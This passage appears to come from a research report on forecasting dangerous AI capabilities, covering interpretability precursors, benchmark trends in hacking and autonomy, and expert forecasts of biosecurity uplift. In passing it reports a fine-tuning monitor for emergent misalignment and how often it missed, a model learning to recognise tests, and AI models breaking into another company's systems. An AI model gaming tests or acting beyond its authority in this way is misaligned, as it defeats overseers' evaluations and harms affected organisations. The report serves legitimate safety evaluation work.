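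The order of events also depended on where researchers set the threshold. OLMo 1B had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens but did not have 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. Howe looked only at the strongest previous-token head and found that it formed first in the OLMo family. The set of induction heads can also change during training. In each of Xu's models, the first and final sets shared only about a third of their combined members, so a monitor that followed particular heads could lose track of the ability.

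Some structures form long after the ability they support begins to improve. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appeared in Pythia models around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which help models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, appeared around step 16,000. Models had already begun to improve at such tasks when the induction heads formed, so evaluators who waited for function-vector heads would have missed the start of the improvement.

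Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, monitored larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for harmful side effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, for example, can make it recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. They measured how far the model's internal activity had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. On datasets they had not used to set up the monitor, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones.

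But the monitor rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the model crossed the behavioural threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It also missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter model. After Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it for that model, it missed 16% of them. It could still save developers money by showing them when to run a more expensive behavioural test.

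Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe memorisation as a promising case for prediction. Partly trained checkpoints were better than smaller finished models at predicting what the final model would memorise, but predicting exactly which passages a model will memorise is still an open problem.

### Abilities that nobody has named

Howe limits the claim to named abilities with known precursors and points out that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor. For an unlisted threat, evaluators don't know which structure to look for or which behaviour to test alongside it. They also don't know what training data to remove, so they can't set up blocked runs in the same way.

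A more general method would have to detect important internal changes without anyone specifying which ability they support. Howe tested a similar signal, which required no labels, in earlier grokking experiments. At first it gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs. It gave false alarms in blocked runs and had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approaching ability.

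Other methods can find changes that nobody specified. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, which groups pieces of text by when the model's loss on them changes. The groups can reveal concepts that a model learned abruptly, even when the overall loss curve shows no abrupt change. Another method, which tracked the complexity of each attention head, revealed a previously undocumented circuit in a two-layer model. Both methods detected real changes without a test for them, but neither predicted an ability before it appeared.

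Evaluators would still have to work out what an unfamiliar change allowed a model to do and whether it could cause harm. They would also need to know how often similar changes lead to no new ability, since training produces many of them. They could measure this on known abilities without telling the people running the method which abilities they were. To predict a date, they would need something like Howe's ratio that holds across different abilities, and so far there is evidence for only one ability.

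*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) suggests examining a model's internal activity on ordinary text and using the results to predict which kinds of input will cause problems. Evaluators could check those predictions with new tests, without choosing a type of failure in advance. But the paper notes that current explanations are often too unreliable for this. The same internal feature can affect several behaviours, and changing it does not always have the same effect.

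### Comparing a new model with an old one

Evaluators can also look for unexpected changes by comparing a new model's internals with those of a model they already know, a method called model diffing. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) present it as a way to find "unknown unknowns", meaning new tendencies that existing tests do not cover. They used a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe the internal activity of two models with one set of features. They reserved some features for each model to make differences easier to find.

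Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Without searching for anything in particular, they found a feature in Qwen that controlled censorship and support for the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for claims of American superiority, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. They confirmed these findings by strengthening or weakening the features and seeing how the models' answers changed.

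This is the most direct evidence that researchers can find something inside a model without first specifying what to look for. However, the features they highlight concern what models tend to say or refuse, and none is a new dangerous capability. The crosscoder was also trained only on web text and chats, so it could easily miss an ability that shows up mainly on genetic data.

False positives are another problem. In a simulation where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the true differences, their method found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also reported more false ones. They consider this a good trade-off for safety, which is reasonable if people have time to check the results. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can make an old feature look new by changing how the model represents it, so they recommend treating each apparent difference as a hypothesis.

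*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) includes a useful check of its method for detecting small changes from fine-tuning. The method found no spurious differences between two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. But identical copies are an easier test than a model before and after harmless training, which would change some of its internal activity.

Model diffing can help evaluators add threats to their list, but only once the new model exists. Developers can start earlier by comparing checkpoints during training, as Anthropic did when it tracked how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests. If a comparison reveals an unfamiliar ability, evaluators can look for its internal precursors in earlier checkpoints, which could help them forecast it in the next model.

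## Trends in released models and where they broke

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the progress of models that companies have already released. They need only each model's release date and test results, so they don't have to see inside a model or train one. Trends like these have tracked general ability fairly well for years. In April 2026, however, one model's hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend, which gives some idea of how far off these forecasts can be.

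### From a release date to a score

Forecasters often add a step to Ruan and colleagues' method. They first extrapolate a broad measure of ability, which tends to rise in a straight line over time, and then use an S-shaped curve to convert the projected value into a score.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), a project with Apollo Research, compared six methods of predicting AI agents' test scores. Each method started from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, then used it to predict the score. That measure was either the single factor that Ruan and colleagues had extracted from many tests or the chess-style Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

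Starting from the release date x, the two steps are

z = c·x + d

score = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u = g·z + h

Here z is general ability, and the forecasters fit the constants c, d, g and h to past models. They fit the first line only to the best models of their time, and the second curve to all models. If u starts at 0 and rises by 1 each year, the score goes from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. Steady progress in general ability therefore raises the score by large amounts in the middle of the scale and small amounts near the top.

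To check the methods on past data, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for the best models, in percentage points over six tests, were:

| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
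| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the factor from many tests | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The date may predict well because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. But even the best method was typically off by 8 points, and some of the periods it had to predict were only two months long. The check provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

### Apollo's forecasts for 2026

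For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, because companies had mostly stopped publishing training compute. They made a low estimate for models with a simple set of tools and a high one that also used the best publicly reported results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

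They published these forecasts in February 2025, with 95% intervals for the dates:

| Test | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Date of a strong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% by March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 55% | 66% | 90% by December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 0.73 | none | 1.0, an expert's level, by December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

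The software forecast was roughly on course at first. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the best SWE-bench score at about 75%. Tracing the high forecast back from January gives a score in the high 70s for August.

The hacking forecast was too slow. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, and *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the model as essentially saturating Cybench. That probably means it scored above 90%, eight months before the central forecast and at the edge of the forecast interval. If an earlier model passed 90% first, as may have happened, the forecast's error would be larger.

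Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might err in this direction. They fitted the curves almost entirely to models that improved through more training, just as developers began building models that reason at length before answering. They also noted that few people had tried hard to get good Cybench results, so even the high estimate started from weak scores.

The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years. A forecast that wide is hard to prove wrong and doesn't help much in deciding when to have precautions ready.

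### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend in AI ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Pay skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, METR has to estimate the time instead.
2. Have the model attempt each task six times.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success against the length of the task.
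4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 25 minutes at 80%. These figures measure task difficulty by how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. GPT-5's success varied even among tasks of similar length. On those of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore carry out some attacks that take people much longer than its time horizon.

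The estimated rate of growth depends on where the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 6.5 months since 2019, every 4.3 months since 2023 and every 2.9 months since 2024. METR had just enlarged its set of tasks, which barely changed the figure for the whole period but cut the estimate since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had already reported signs of a faster pace, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

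Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. A forecaster at the end of that year would have predicted about 16 hours a year later if the horizon doubled every seven months, or 40 hours if it doubled every four. Growth in 2026 was closer to the faster rate. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. According to figures from The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

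The measurements have become much less precise as models have improved. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR first reported 14.5 hours and then corrected a mistake in the analysis, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recounts. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. An early version of Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

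METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks to the tests that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on some tasks but that models were weaker on those that needed judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

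Two reanalyses help show how far to trust METR's time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This uneven scale could explain some of the apparent changes in the speed of progress.

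### Time horizons for hacking

AISI measures time horizons for hacking in a similar way, but at 80% success and with only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. Three months later, it estimated 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The second estimate did not depend on one unusual result, since leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

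AISI could not say by how much, because both models succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks. Only six tasks took 8 hours or more, and none took longer than 12. It was unclear whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI also warned that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

The ability also improved without a new model release. A later version of Mythos Preview took over "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

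Lyptus Research, a security research firm, found a similar acceleration using its own tests and ten professional experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. In those tests, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours, a quarter of its horizon on METR's tasks.

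### The jump of April 2026

Epoch AI measured the jump by adapting its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. In June 2026, Epoch built a cyber version from about fifteen hacking tests and fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025.

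Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending the line would have put a model this good at about November 2026, but it arrived in April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some people doubted that there was a jump, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about equally well on many tests. According to Epoch, several of those tests were too easy to show a difference, and some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. The size of the jump is still uncertain. *How good is Mythos?* cautions that some of the data fit a model exactly on trend as well as they fit one several months ahead. But in July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported another large leap above the earlier trend, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second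 leap, by a different company's model, makes it less likely that the first was a fluke of measurement.

The index mostly measures how well models exploit weaknesses in software, which means working out how to use a weakness to take control. An attacker must first find the weakness, such as a line of code that mishandles memory. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in exploiting weaknesses. Earlier models could rarely get a program to run code of their choosing, but Mythos Preview often could.

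It's less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for people to search with the model, so the rise could reflect more searching. The best counterexample to a large improvement is curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview mostly improved on them by making fewer false reports and better judging which vulnerabilities mattered.

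Even for a threat that evaluators had listed and measured for years, the ability to find weaknesses and the closely related ability to exploit them may have improved at different speeds. Evaluators who extrapolated from the trend in finding weaknesses might have had little warning of the jump in exploiting them.

The break also makes it harder to forecast misuse. AISI and the testing company Irregular judged that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, had hacking abilities between those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out four to seven months earlier. Epoch doubts that this lag can be used, as it normally could, to estimate when criminals might get something as strong as Mythos Preview, because nobody knows how long other developers will need to repeat such an unusual jump.

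### Whether the trend is now steeper

A one-off jump and a steeper trend lead to different forecasts. Suppose that in April 2026, a dangerous capability was 24 months away on the old trend. After a one-off jump of seven months, it would be 17 months away, in September 2027. If progress also became twice as fast from then on, the capability would arrive around the end of 2026.

A METR study of how much Anthropic's AI systems were accelerating the company's research provides direct evidence that progress has sped up. Using an internal version of the Epoch index, the study found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything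 from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that it guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Released models alone might not have revealed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate was unchanged apart from a single step at Mythos. The models that Anthropic had kept internal made that explanation much harder to believe. Relying on released models is a serious weakness in forecasting autonomy risk, because a model can be dangerous inside the company before outsiders can add it to a graph.

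It is also uncertain whether the faster pace will last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the results rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent a speed-up, but do not rule out such a shortage slowing progress later. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on both METR's measure and the Epoch index had also become about twice as fast in early 2024. If both accelerations are real, the trend has changed slope twice in about two years, and a forecaster who extended the existing trend would have underestimated progress both times.

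### What a trend can tell evaluators about unlisted threats

Trends still deserve considerable weight. Pimpale and colleagues found that both of their general measures rose almost linearly with release date. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and METR found similar growth in other fields, though from different starting levels. Even the jump in hacking was a matter of months. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, Epoch argued that the details would have been hard to predict but that earlier tests had made the ability itself unsurprising.

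This matters for threats that nobody has listed because most of the elaborate ones would need general ability. A developer could use the trend to estimate when models will complete tasks of a certain length, then subtract a buffer for surprises. The seven-month jump suggests a minimum size for that buffer, and the upper end of Epoch's interval would make it 13 months. But one measured jump is weak evidence of how large the next will be. Also, if progress becomes twice as fast, a seven-month buffer will last only three and a half months.

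Small disagreements about what to measure can have as much effect on a date as the jump did. If time horizons double every four months, each disagreement below shifts the date by the amount shown:

| Source of disagreement | Ratio of horizons | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Possible systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 | 5 months |
| Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks or on Lyptus's hacking tasks | 4 | 8 months |
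| GPT-5 at 50% or at 80% success | 5.5 | 10 months |
| Test-based estimates or real work at OpenAI and Google (Naam) | 33–41 | 20–21 months |

The last row comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared estimates based on METR's tests with the companies' data on their own research. It also found that the gap between the two was widening, so a forecaster could not correct for it by adding a fixed delay. Epoch has seen a similar gap at its own office, as Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Both of the models at the top of the general index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

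Suppose evaluators knew that an unlisted threat would take a skilled person between one working day and one working month. At a doubling time of four months, models would need over 17 months to progress from day-long tasks to month-long ones. Even if the trend held perfectly, the forecast would span that whole period, and evaluators usually have no grounds for assuming even that range.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has produced large gains in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check just as easily whether an exploit works. This trend suggests that threats whose steps can be scored automatically will probably become usable before those that depend on judgement or on months of laboratory work. Evaluators could use this to decide where to search first, but it isn't enough to list the threats or predict when they will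 become usable.

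## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Drawing a trend line requires past scores, which don't exist for many dangers. People can still make forecasts by drawing on what they know about viruses, laboratories or the companies that build AI. Since 2022, several groups have asked experts and superforecasters when AI would reach particular abilities, and many of the answers can now be checked because the dates have passed.

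### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

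Four of those questions asked how well AI would do on a test or in a competition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
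| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the domain experts' about 1 in 500. They weren't independent, because general progress in language models raised all the scores together. It is therefore fairer to count this as one large mistake about the speed of progress than as four separate ones. That mistake still matters, because predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive depends on estimating the speed of progress.

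The forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024, so they did not simply expect all technology to move slowly. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60, while the true figure was 0.01.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The no-change rule would have done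 very badly on the AI questions.

Better incentives would probably not have prevented these underestimates. *AI forecasting two years in*, a review of other forecasts for MATH and MMLU, expressed some optimism that experts could predict such scores accurately with a bit of training and the right incentives. But the tournament rewarded accuracy and included people with proven records, who still underestimated the scores.

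A low probability can still be useful if someone acts on it. A developer who prepared for every ability with at least a 5% chance of arriving would have prepared for olympiad gold using the domain experts' forecasts, but not using the superforecasters' forecasts.

### A virology test that AI passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was closer to the work of safety evaluators. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

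One question was when a model would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well the virologists themselves did, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than forecast.

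The result probably wasn't a quirk of one test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting.

The experts had identified this ability as an important warning sign. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. They got the date badly wrong even though they knew which threat to watch and had a specific test to warn of it.

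Part of their mistake was misjudging what models could already do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, explains that the respondents answered before models were compared with virologists. Organisers can easily fix this by testing current models first and sharing the results, so that forecasters don't have to guess the starting point.

### Novices in the laboratory

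Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a trial that ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

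The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a lesson on using language models, but no protocols and no human help. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main question was how many would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

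Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict this before the results came out:

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| What happened | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

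At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. Dropouts explain little of the difference. Of the 64 people in that group who attended nearly every session, at most four (about 6%) completed the core tasks.

The forecasters clearly misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner, but the trial is weaker evidence against their view of how much AI helps. Their medians implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3. Both groups had so few successes that the 95% interval for the true ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out the forecasters' figure.

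There were also signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

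The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the true success rates, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work was to learn. However, they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, an increase of a third, from 30% to 40%. Only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so their larger errors are not a good reason to leave virologists out of future panels.

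*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models can enable people with limited training to perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In the laboratory, however, Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model that outperforms virologists at troubleshooting can therefore be much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't yet use a pipette properly.

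### How forecasters responded to the trial

After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their expectations for future trials. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. In a group of 77, that would be about five people, one more than in 2025. For 2030 they predicted 11%.

This looks like an overreaction, and the new forecast may be too low. The same forecasters had expected 27% with 2025 models, but after one trial they expected less than half of that with 2030 models. The trial gave good evidence about what novices could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but much less about how fast that would change.

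The forecasters' estimates of the danger itself changed less. Parry and colleagues asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% at first and 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results.

The first figure is odd given the earlier study, whose experts put the baseline at 0.3% and said it should rise to 1.5% once a model matched the top virologists. A model had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the median was still 0.3%, for an event that was if anything defined more broadly. The respondents were not the same people, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But the result suggests that a warning sign experts agree on in advance may not change many minds when it appears.

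### The survey of 421 people

The broadest recent check is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most found it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Respondents were fairly junior and tended to expect rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the results. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

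| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
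| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five tests, the ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration. Epoch later corrected the OSWorld result, so that row may be slightly off. On the other two questions, the average was only 65%. The 81% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on only five outcomes, even though hundreds of people forecast them.

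The FrontierMath forecast was also accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made afterwards were too high, so the overall median almost exactly matched the result.

Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the test most closely tied to a dangerous capability. Epoch suggests two reasons, based on the forecasters' explanations. Some thought the problems were hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would bring. The second reason matters to anyone who writes forecasting questions, because the best published score depends partly on what companies choose to publish.

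Extending a trend would not have solved the problem, however. Pimpale and colleagues' more optimistic curves came within four percentage points of the survey's medians on two benchmarks. Both sets of forecasts were too low on Cybench, which tests hacking, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing. The survey respondents did better than the curves on RE-Bench, although that result came from only five of the seven tasks.

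Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. For these forecasts it is (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time.

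A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. The forecasts on that question therefore couldn't be scored, even if they correctly predicted how persuasive models would become.

Epoch counts the weapons question as a case where people underestimated how much models would help non-experts, while forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated it. These results don't directly conflict, because OpenAI was judging later models, and it judged whether a model could give meaningful help, whereas the trial counted how many novices finished the job. But whether forecasters seem to underestimate or overestimate how much models help with biological weapons depends partly on the measure.

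### Forecasts that events overtook

Forecasts can also go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who had come third among the 421 forecasters, predicted that by the end of the year the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at a 50% success rate. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, Cotra had raised the estimate to over 100 hours, more than twice the original 80th percentile.

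A larger group made a similar mistake that spring. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted what the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

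Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, close to the average since 2019. Had the panel used METR's faster rate for the period since 2023, it would have forecast almost six hours.

The panel was also forecasting from an outdated starting point. When the survey opened, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for almost two weeks. That model could already nearly do what the experts predicted the best model would do by December, but its performance had not yet been measured. The virology forecast had the same weakness, since a panel that relies on published results will always be somewhat behind current capabilities.

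The same experts thought a model would not manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success until 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. Even if each doubling took seven months, a model would get there in early 2027. Progress could slow down, but it would have to slow down a lot, and soon, for the experts' median forecast to be right.

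### When people forecast well

The surveys suggest that people are better at forecasting test scores than real-world effects. The 2025 forecasts were mostly close on the tests, but were about half the true figure for revenue and three times the true figure for public concern. In the laboratory trial, forecasters also overestimated how much a model's knowledge would help novices.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that they build up faster than they are put to use. He was discussing a technology that needs approval city by city. Criminals don't need approval, but they do need materials, practice and time, which may also delay them.

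Two of the worst misses, on the olympiad and the virology test, were also forecasts of test scores, so we can't conclude that test scores are easy to predict. The successful forecasts all looked about a year ahead and started from recent scores. The tournament's forecasters had to look almost three years ahead, and the virology respondents did not know how models compared with the teams they were asked about.

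Evaluators most need expert judgement when there is no trend to extend, but experts have a poor record in those cases. When there is a trend, their forecasts are often about as accurate as simply extending it.

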